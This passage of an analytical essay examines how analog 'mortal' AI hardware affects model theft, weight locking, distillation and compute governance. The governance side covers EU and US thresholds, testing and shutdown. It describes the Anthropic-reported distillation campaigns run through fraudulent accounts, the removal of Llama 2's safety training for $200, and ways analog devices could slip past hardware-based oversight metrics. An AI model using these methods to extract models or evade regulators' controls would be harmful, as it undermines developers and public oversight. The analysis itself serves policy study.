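An analog array could provide the key as well as store the model. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) estimates that one block of memristors could supply 10,000 to 100,000 bits of key material, using the same random variation that limits its precision. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) uses one memristor array for both jobs. The array produces the key, the chip decrypts the weights, and the array then stores the decrypted weights so that it can multiply by them. The encryption protects the weights on their way to the chip, but once they are in the array, anyone who can read it can take them.

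One optical design comes closer to mortal computation. In *Reconfigurable Silicon Photonics Extreme Learning Machine with Random Non-linearities as Neural Processor* (2025), random manufacturing offsets make each chip respond to light differently. Training on the same task therefore gives each chip its own digital weights, which the researchers turn into a key that identifies the chip. In most physical unclonable function (PUF) schemes, the key is unrelated to what the model has learned, so an owner can encrypt the same trained model for a thousand devices without retraining it.

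### Soft and hard locks

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested several ways to lock a digital model so that it works properly only on approved hardware. Their aim is to make a stolen model inconvenient to use. They assume the attacker has the model's weights and design but no approved machine. The locks aren't meant to stop someone who can physically reach such a machine or make sophisticated measurements of its power use or timing. They also state that "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security", since a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around them.

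A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. One version relies on pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero so that chips with the right circuits can skip them. The owner fine-tunes the model with this loss:

L = L_allowed + λ(ε − L_forbidden)²

L_allowed is the model's ordinary loss at the permitted level of pruning, and L_forbidden is its loss at a level the owner wants to block. The second term is smallest when the forbidden version has a loss of ε. For image networks, Clifford and colleagues set λ to 1 and ε to 5. With the usual measure of loss, 5 means the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.7%, which is worse than guessing at random among ten categories. One network kept its 93% accuracy at the permitted level but fell to 10% when the researchers removed a quarter of its weights.

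A machine without the right circuits can imitate them in software. In one test, this slowed a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to about half its normal speed. That might make selling access to a stolen model unprofitable, but it would matter little to a thief who only wanted a working copy. Further training can also weaken a soft lock. One locked image network recovered most of its accuracy in about five passes through the data, though networks with locks against lighter pruning never quite matched an unlocked model. The researchers also failed to make a useful lock between two 8-bit number formats, because the formats were too similar.

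A hard lock scrambles or encrypts the weights with a fingerprint taken from the hardware. A small image network scored 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10% with a wrong one. The strength of the lock depends on how many fingerprints are possible. Clifford and colleagues made one fingerprint by counting how many clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. This gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible fingerprints, and some different products gave the same count. A physically unclonable function (PUF) in the processor's memory can give more than 256 bits, which makes too many possible fingerprints to guess.

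Clifford and colleagues also made each guess slower to check. Weights decrypted with the wrong key normally look like random data, so an attacker can quickly reject them. They rearranged the data before encrypting it so that even a wrong key produces plausible-looking weights, and the attacker has to run the model to test each guess. For their small network, each guess took about 1.3 seconds of processor time, so trying a million fingerprints would take about 16 days. The same check would take much longer with a large model, but a 20-bit lock would still be weak protection for weights worth millions of dollars.

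Hard locks can also shut out legitimate users. Clifford and colleagues warn that ageing hardware, driver updates and small chip revisions could change the fingerprint. An owner who still had the original weights could lock a new copy to the changed machine.

### Accelerators with a key inside

Logic locking puts a secret key in the chip and changes the model so that it needs that key. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this to large generative models. Suppose a layer should multiply its inputs, 3 and 1, by the weights 2 and 5 and add the results, giving 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. The owner releases the weights in the wrong order, as 5 and 2. An ordinary chip calculates 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17. A chip with the key swaps the inputs first and gets 1 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 11.

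In matrix form, if x holds the incoming values, W the weights and K the swap, the chip calculates:

(xK)(KᵀW) = xW

In LLA, the owner publishes the scrambled weights, KᵀW, and only the chip holds K. An earlier scheme, HPNN, used its key to select which units had the sign of their input reversed. HPNN required the owner to train the model with the key from the beginning, while LLA works on existing models.

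Large models are difficult to lock with a key because they tolerate a lot of damage. Li and colleagues cite a study in which removing a quarter of the layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model only slightly reduced its performance. Their method, LLA, therefore scrambles the few values that have an unusually large effect on the output. An attacker might find those values and try every order, so LLA first spreads their influence over many others with a mathematical rotation. An attacker who guesses part of the key then recovers little. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the model's computation.

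Li and colleagues assume a fairly powerful attacker, who has all the published weights and some of the training data and can query a working copy, but can't read the key inside the chip. The protection depends mostly on that last assumption. A published file has one correct key, which every licensed chip has to hold or be able to produce, so one leaked key would unlock the file for everyone. LLA resisted the attacks its designers tried, but such results may not last. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a shared weakness in several published schemes that disguise weights in a different way.

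### One model in every chip

The startup Taalas binds a model to hardware much more literally, by wiring Llama 3.1 8B into a chip. No one can load a different model onto the chip, but the company's chief executive, Bajic, says in his announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that customers can still add small adapters.

Taalas builds its chip from a finished model, so the chip itself has learned nothing, though it resembles mortal computation. The company says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change from one model to the next. A factory can make as many identical chips as customers want, and the owner of a broken chip can buy another with the same weights. The American chipmaker AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own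 graphics processors.

The main difference for a thief is that weights recovered from a Taalas chip, unlike those from a mortal computer, would work on any suitable machine, because the factory built digital values into the chip. Recovering them might be very difficult, but somebody would have to do it only once. Theft isn't a concern for the first chip, because it uses Llama's weights, which are public. A developer with a private model would also have to share it with the people who prepare and manufacture the chip, which would give a thief more places to look for the file.

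### No file and no backup

Locks and fixed-weight chips both start with a portable model, which a thief could still copy from wherever the owner keeps it. A strictly mortal model has no such original for a thief to copy or for the owner to restore from.

| How the owner keeps the model | What a thief gets from a copied file | What a thief gets by reading one device | What the owner does if the device fails |
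|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary portable model | A working model | A working model | Loads the file onto another machine |
| Portable model with a hardware lock | A scrambled model, or a working one from the original file | A working model, if the device holds unlocked weights | Locks a new copy to another machine |
| Model built into a Taalas chip | A working model, from the file used to design the chip | A working model, if anyone can read the chip | Buys another chip |
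| Strictly mortal model | Nothing, because there is no file | Weights that need repair or retraining | Teaches a new device |

Suppose a device has a 5% chance of failing each year. A mortal model would then have about a 60% chance of surviving for ten years. If a company kept a portable model on three such devices and replaced any that failed at the end of each year, it would lose the model only if all three failed in the same year. The chance of that happening over ten years is about 0.1% if the failures are independent. A single fire could destroy all three devices, but the company could easily keep one of them in a different city.

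Damage that leaves the device running could be harder to deal with. The 2023 survey of memristor security warns that an attacker might alter a network's weights to make it less accurate. The owner of a portable model can compare its weights with the original file and reload that file if they differ. A mortal computer's weights are supposed to change as it learns, so its owner would have no correct version to compare them with and could discover the damage only by testing the device's behavior.

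A partial backup might be possible. If a device had readout circuits, its owner could record its settings and later write them back to the same device, which would undo sabotage as long as the hardware hadn't changed much. The record would be no more useful to a thief than weights read directly from the chip. The record couldn't restore a device that had burned or gone missing. A recording of the device's answers could help to teach a replacement, but it would also help a thief to teach a copy. None of the security papers discusses backups for a strictly mortal model, so these points are inferences from how such a device would work.

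### Learning from the answers

Binding weights to a device can't prevent distillation. Developers of portable models already face it on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

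Anthropic says the developers targeted Claude's strongest abilities, including coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would provide material for teaching another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Some of the accounts came through companies that resell access to AI models, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

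These are one company's findings about its competitors. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) described the disclosure as adding to American concern that Chinese firms were gaining an improper advantage. Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence, partly from technical records of the requests, but it doesn't measure how much the rival models improved. Its statement is therefore good evidence that distillation without permission happens on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

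The developers were probably using Claude's answers to improve models they had already trained. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used to train a large language model from scratch.

A single mortal computer would be much slower to copy this way. At 10 tokens a second, it would take about 51 years to produce 16 billion tokens. Claude could answer thousands of accounts at once because Anthropic can run many copies of it. But if a manufacturer had used the same teacher model to train 10,000 mortal devices, a rival with access to all of them could collect the same number of tokens in less than two days. The devices would give slightly different answers, but this might not affect a student model much if it learned from all of them.

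Anthropic's defences depend on seeing the questions. It looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, shares information with other developers and cloud companies, and checks some customers more carefully. The maker of a household device would see none of the questions if the customer used it offline, and would have no account to close. Huang and colleagues likewise say it is hard to count the questions someone puts to an analog chip they own. They consider this kind of copying easier to begin than reading out the weights, though the thief still has to pay for training.

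Another proposed lock stores one layer's weights on the chip in a shuffled order and uses a key to put the layer's inputs into the matching order. The key disappears when the power goes off, so the user has to obtain it again each time. With a random key, the simulated network scored below 20%. The chance that a random key gets at least n positions right is at most 1/n!. The network would still work too well if half of 128 positions were right, but the chance of guessing that many is less than one in 10⁸⁹. The lock could stop someone who had stolen the chip without its key. It wouldn't stop a paying customer, who needs the key to use the device, from recording as many of its answers as they liked.

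## What would happen to compute governance?

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on the hardware that trains and runs it. Governments focus on hardware because it can't be copied as easily as algorithms, datasets or model weights. Mortal computation could make this oversight harder, because the hardware might be cheap, use little power and be difficult to measure. But it would also tie each model to a physical object that a government could find, count and confiscate.

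*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make AI hardware governable. It is detectable, because large clusters of processors need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a processor can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count processors and compare their performance. Its supply chain is concentrated, because only a few companies can make the best chips.

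They doubt that new kinds of hardware will change this soon. They consider optical computing mostly speculative, and they think neuromorphic chips are mainly useful for running finished models and will probably still need the existing chip industry in the short term. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) describes a more urgent problem. It says neuromorphic chips are moving out of the laboratory and suit products such as medical devices and vehicles, which may keep learning with little human oversight. Recent experiments partly support both views. Memristor networks can now learn, not just run finished models, but the largest one in the bear experiment had only about 8,000 memristors.

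### Finding the hardware and controlling who has it

AI supercomputers are hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellite images would show most of these, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial building.

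A mortal computer might be much easier to hide. One with a trillion weights, learning from a trillion tokens in 116 days by equilibrium propagation, would have to settle its circuit twice for every token. If each settling took 0.035 picojoules per weight, the efficiency assumed earlier for the toaster's multiplications, the machine would draw about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. This leaves out the power needed for everything else in the machine, and nobody has built one. But even at ten times that power, it could run in an ordinary workshop without attracting attention.

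A developer could use the energy savings to build a bigger machine, so anyone trying to train the world's most capable model would probably still fill a large building, whatever processors they used. Efficient analog hardware would therefore be most useful for hiding systems that are much less capable than the best.

Mortal computers would still be physical objects, so a government could restrict who buys them. It would have less control after the sale. Most people who use advanced AI processors rent them from cloud companies, which can cut off a customer at any time. The maker of a $1,000 appliance cannot cut off its owner in this way. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would check a digital certificate and stop working when it expired. A manufacturer could add such a digital circuit to an analog device, but it would make the device more expensive, and a maker trying to avoid regulation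 would leave it out.

Another proposal is to limit the connections between chips so that nobody can link thousands of them into a cluster. This could still work if a large analog system consisted of many small chips. A trillion weights, for example, would need about 12,500 chips with the capacity of Mythic's M1076. But limiting connections wouldn't restrict a small device that learns on its own.

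### Who could make it

The supply of the best digital chips depends on very few companies. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below in 2020. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designs more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors. A government that can influence these three companies can influence most of the world's supply.

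Analog chips may not need the most advanced factories. TetraMem's latest design is for a 12-nanometre process, while Sastry and colleagues count only chips at 7 nanometres or below as high-end. More factories can make 12-nanometre chips, though these factories are still expensive and easy for governments to identify. The supply chain would become much harder to control if manufacturers learned to grow useful computers outside chip plants, as Hinton imagined.

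Export controls could give countries a reason to develop this hardware. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that further controls on compute would give rival countries more incentive to build their own computing ecosystems. A country that couldn't buy advanced digital chips might find analog chips from older factories attractive even if they were less accurate. This is an inference, since the paper's argument doesn't cover analog hardware.

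Regulating cheap devices would also affect far more people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so governments can restrict them without interfering with phones or washing machines. They recommend leaving consumer hardware out of compute governance, partly to protect privacy. If language models ran on the same kind of chip as a pump sensor, officials would have to ignore some capable AI systems or inspect many harmless appliances.

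### Europe's training threshold

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to help identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Kashif and colleagues give the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are arithmetic operations on digital numbers. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, because training takes about six operations per weight per token. A digital model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion training tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 12 times the threshold.

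The trillion-weight mortal computer has no such obvious total. Its circuit settles into a pattern of voltages without multiplying any floating-point numbers. A regulator could try to count the work in several ways, here leaving out the changes to the weights:

| What the regulator counts | Total | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Floating-point operations that the circuit performs | 0 | 0 |
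| One multiplication and one addition per weight for each settling | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 times |
| Operations in a digital simulation with 100 steps per settling | 4 × 10²⁶ | 40 times |

The simulation's total also depends on how precisely someone simulates the circuit. If the time steps were a tenth as long, each settling would take 1,000 steps, which would put the mortal computer at 400 times the EU threshold with no change to the machine.

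Kashif and colleagues make a similar argument about neuromorphic chips, many of which calculate only when a signal arrives. Their main example, which is weaker than the argument, is a test in which IBM's NorthPole chips ran a 3-billion-parameter language model and produced about 73 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. But NorthPole is a digital chip that used 4-bit whole numbers in this test, so its operations are easy to count. A model of that size takes about 6 billion operations per token on any digital chip. The NorthPole system also handled 28 requests at once while the H100 handled one, which made the H100 look less efficient than it would be in a busy data centre. And the European threshold applies to training, whereas this test used a finished model.

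A regulator could deal with NorthPole by counting operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point ones. This wouldn't work for a circuit that settles continuously, because it has no separate operations to count.

### America's measure of chip performance

US export controls measure the chip, whatever model it runs. They use a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

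Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiplications, each followed by an addition, a chip can do per second, and the 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Counted this way, an H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The main export control starts at a TPP of 4,800, with a lower limit for chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area.

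American rules still depended on this measure in late 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers US export controls, allowed case-by-case review of exports to China for some chips with a TPP below 21,000. A rule that took effect on 19 November applies the measure to whole data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. That threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export limits by using chips remotely, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

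The bit length is the difficult part of the formula to apply to an analog chip. A chip with 10 million memristors that reads all of them in 10 nanoseconds does 1,000 trillion multiplications and additions per second. If officials treated its signals as 2-bit numbers, its TPP would be 4,000, below the main limit. It would be 8,000 at 4 bits and 16,000 at 8 bits, slightly more than an H100.

Measuring the chip's actual precision wouldn't settle the question, because precision depends on how long each reading takes. If random noise is the main source of error, each extra bit of precision makes a reading take four times as long. A chip that gives 4-bit answers in 10 nanoseconds would give 5-bit answers in 40, and its TPP would fall from 8,000 to 2,500. If it gave 3-bit answers in 2.5 nanoseconds, its TPP would rise to 24,000, so its official performance would go up as its answers became less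 precise.

Large analog devices would cause another problem, because they have a separate multiplier for every weight. A device that used a trillion weights every 10 nanoseconds at 4-bit precision would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 800 million, equal to about 50,000 H100s. At 0.035 picojoules per multiplication, it would also draw about 3.5 megawatts, enough to destroy a household appliance. If an appliance with the same number of weights used each one only ten times a second, its TPP would be 80. The official figure could therefore differ by a factor of 10 million, depending on whether it measured what the parts could do separately or what the whole device could do without overheating.

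The January rule's second test requires a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth is a sensible measure for a processor that fetches its weights from separate memory. But an analog array stores its weights where it uses them, so it could easily pass this test while doing a great deal of computation.

### How officials have treated analog chips

American officials included analog chips when they introduced these controls. According to Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, the October 2022 rule listed analog and multi-level units separately from digital ones. A year later, officials replaced the relevant paragraph, apparently including the part about analog units. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says they changed the text to simplify exporters' calculations.

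The revised text refers to chips with digital processing units, so it is unclear whether it covers a mostly analog chip. Exporters still couldn't assume that such a chip was exempt. Most analog AI chips contain some digital circuits, and *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that officials named application-specific chips among those they meant to cover. *Classification Details*, an online guide to the US control list, also lists hybrid computers in a separate category.

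If analog chips became important, officials could write a new rule for them that, for instance, counts every analog multiplication as an 8-bit operation and sets a standard reading time. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but exporters would know which chips needed a licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers some evidence that such rule changes can work. After the 2023 revision of the controls, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds, which suggests that the new definition covered the right chips.

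Kashif and colleagues would prefer measures that work on many kinds of hardware, such as the energy a device uses to produce one answer on a standard test. They report that Intel's Loihi 2 chip uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while graphics processors use 10 to 30 millijoules. These figures are useful for choosing an efficient chip but are little help in assessing risk, because the graphics processors use at least 4,000 times as much energy for about the same accuracy.

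Their other suggested measure is the share of a device's weights that change over a given period:

weight-change ratio = weights changed ÷ total weights

Many neuromorphic chips can signal when their learning rule changes a weight, so an inspector could track this ratio without reading the weights. A sudden increase might mean the device was learning something new or that somebody had tampered with it.

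The ratio would be less informative for a mortal computer. A small number of weights can have a large effect, as with the adapters of Li, Wu and Chen, which were about 0.4% the size of the weights they modified. Analog weights can also drift for reasons other than the learning rule, and this wouldn't trigger the signal. A low ratio therefore wouldn't prove that a device still behaved as it did in its last test.

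### Testing a model that has no copies

Regulators could test what models can do instead of relying on hardware measurements. They can test one copy of a portable model and check that the others use the same file. If the software and settings also match, the results apply to every copy. Test results for a mortal computer apply only to that device, and perhaps only while its weights stay much the same.

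Testing a random sample of devices would help but could miss rare problems. If inspectors tested 300 of 10,000 devices and found no dangerous behaviour, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the devices had it, but that could still mean almost 100 dangerous devices. If only one device were dangerous, they would have to test 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Each test would also take longer. If a thorough evaluation required 10 million tokens of answers, a device that produced 10 tokens a second would need about 12 days. An evaluator with a portable model could run 1,000 copies at the same speed and finish in about 17 minutes. The copies could all start in the same state, whereas a mortal computer might learn from early questions and answer later ones differently. Its maker could add a switch that stops learning during tests, but the device would start changing again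 once learning was turned back on.

Some mortal computers are easier to audit than Kashif and colleagues suggest. They argue that neuromorphic systems resist all three common kinds of audit: asking a system questions, inspecting its weights, and examining records of its development. But inspectors can ask an analog device questions, and they can read its weights if it has readout circuits, as in the bear experiment. Another laboratory would find it harder to repeat the inspectors' results, because it would have to borrow the same device, which might have changed in the meantime.

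Development records could be a greater problem. Kashif and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires documentation of the data used to develop high-risk systems, which works only if training data can be separated from everyday use. A household device might learn from years of family conversation. Its owner would have good reasons not to record it all for an inspector, and visitors might never have agreed to have their words used as training data.

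Accidents would be harder to investigate too. If a portable model gives a driver dangerous advice, investigators can load the same version and ask it the same question repeatedly, with small changes, to find the cause. If a crash destroys a mortal computer, its weights are lost, and even if the computer survives, every experiment might alter it unless investigators can stop it from learning.

### Correcting it or shutting it down

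As with any update, a developer would have to teach a correction to each mortal computer separately. If the correction made things worse, the owner could undo it only with an earlier record of the device's settings, which drift might have made outdated. The developer of a portable model could restore the old file. These points, and those below about shutdown, are inferences from how such devices would work.

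Harmful changes to a model would also be harder to spread. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics processor. They could do this because Meta had published the weights, and anyone who did the same could put the altered model online. Someone could retrain a mortal computer in the same way, but the altered weights would stay on that device.

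Mortal computation could help regulators most with shutting models down. Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating the use of AI isn't enough, because nobody can reliably find every copy of a model. They rate trained models low for detectability and quantifiability and medium for excludability, but hardware high for all three. A strictly mortal model is part of its hardware, so some of the advantages of governing hardware would extend to the model.

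One proposal is an international register of AI chips. At present, such a register could show who owned a processor but not which models it had run. For mortal computers, each entry could also identify a model, and an inspector could check that the device was still where its owner said it was. Customs officers could stop the model from leaving the country by stopping the device, whereas people can send portable models abroad over the internet. Morrison Foerster reports that a November rule removed the US export classification for AI model weights, part of a set of rules that the government had said in 2025 it wouldn't enforce.

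Authorities could stop a model without destroying its device. Memristors keep their settings without power, so officials could switch off the device and store it while a court decided what to do. Destroying the device would end the model, unless somebody had recorded its answers or trained a student model from it.

This advantage depends on knowing where the devices are. A government could keep track of 20 large machines in research laboratories much more easily than 10,000 appliances bought for cash. Officials would also have to visit each appliance that had no internet connection to switch it off, because it couldn't receive a remote command.

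### With and without a digital teacher

If every capable AI system were strictly mortal, governments would have to rely mostly on controlling physical devices. Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment, since both use equipment that is hard to obtain and can produce something dangerous. The comparison fits a mortal model better than a portable one, because a mortal model, like uranium, has to be moved physically. The comparison is still imperfect, because a mortal computer can teach another device what it has learned.

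Compute thresholds would be of little use under mortal computation unless governments found a new way to measure analog training. Inspectors would need to know who had capable devices and what each could do. That might be manageable if capable devices were large and rare, but if they were cheap and common, there could be too many to inspect, even though nobody could copy them.

Compute thresholds could still apply if manufacturers kept large digital models to teach the devices. Training the trillion-weight digital model in the example above would take 12 times as many operations as the EU threshold. Producing its answers for a trillion tokens of lessons would take about another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, probably in a data centre that officials could find. A regulator could require tests of the model before the manufacturer used it for teaching, and could stop new lessons if the tests went badly.

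Testing the teacher would be much easier than testing every student, but it wouldn't replace tests of the students. Stanton and colleagues found that students can give different answers from their teachers even when both have the same design, and mortal devices would continue to learn after leaving the factory. The regulator could also lose control of the lessons once somebody recorded them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives reasons to think that data centres would remain the right focus for compute governance. It argues that spreading the work across many home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible, and that those with the most compute will probably continue to have the most capable AI. On this view, governments can concentrate on the most advanced systems and accept that older capabilities will spread. Sastry and colleagues suggest using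 the compute that governments can control to develop defences against harmful uses of the rest.

This strategy works less well if a small model can do serious harm. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues use AlphaFold 2 to show that a specialised system can be very capable without much compute, and they worry that similar models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A mortal device with that ability would be dangerous even if digital models in data centres were much more capable.

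Analog chips that run portable models could cause problems sooner. They already exist, and the American performance measure suits them poorly. They also lack the advantages of a model that exists in only one place. Policy researchers have paid less attention to them than to graphics processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to build regulation into AI hardware, largely excludes neuromorphic and optical computing.
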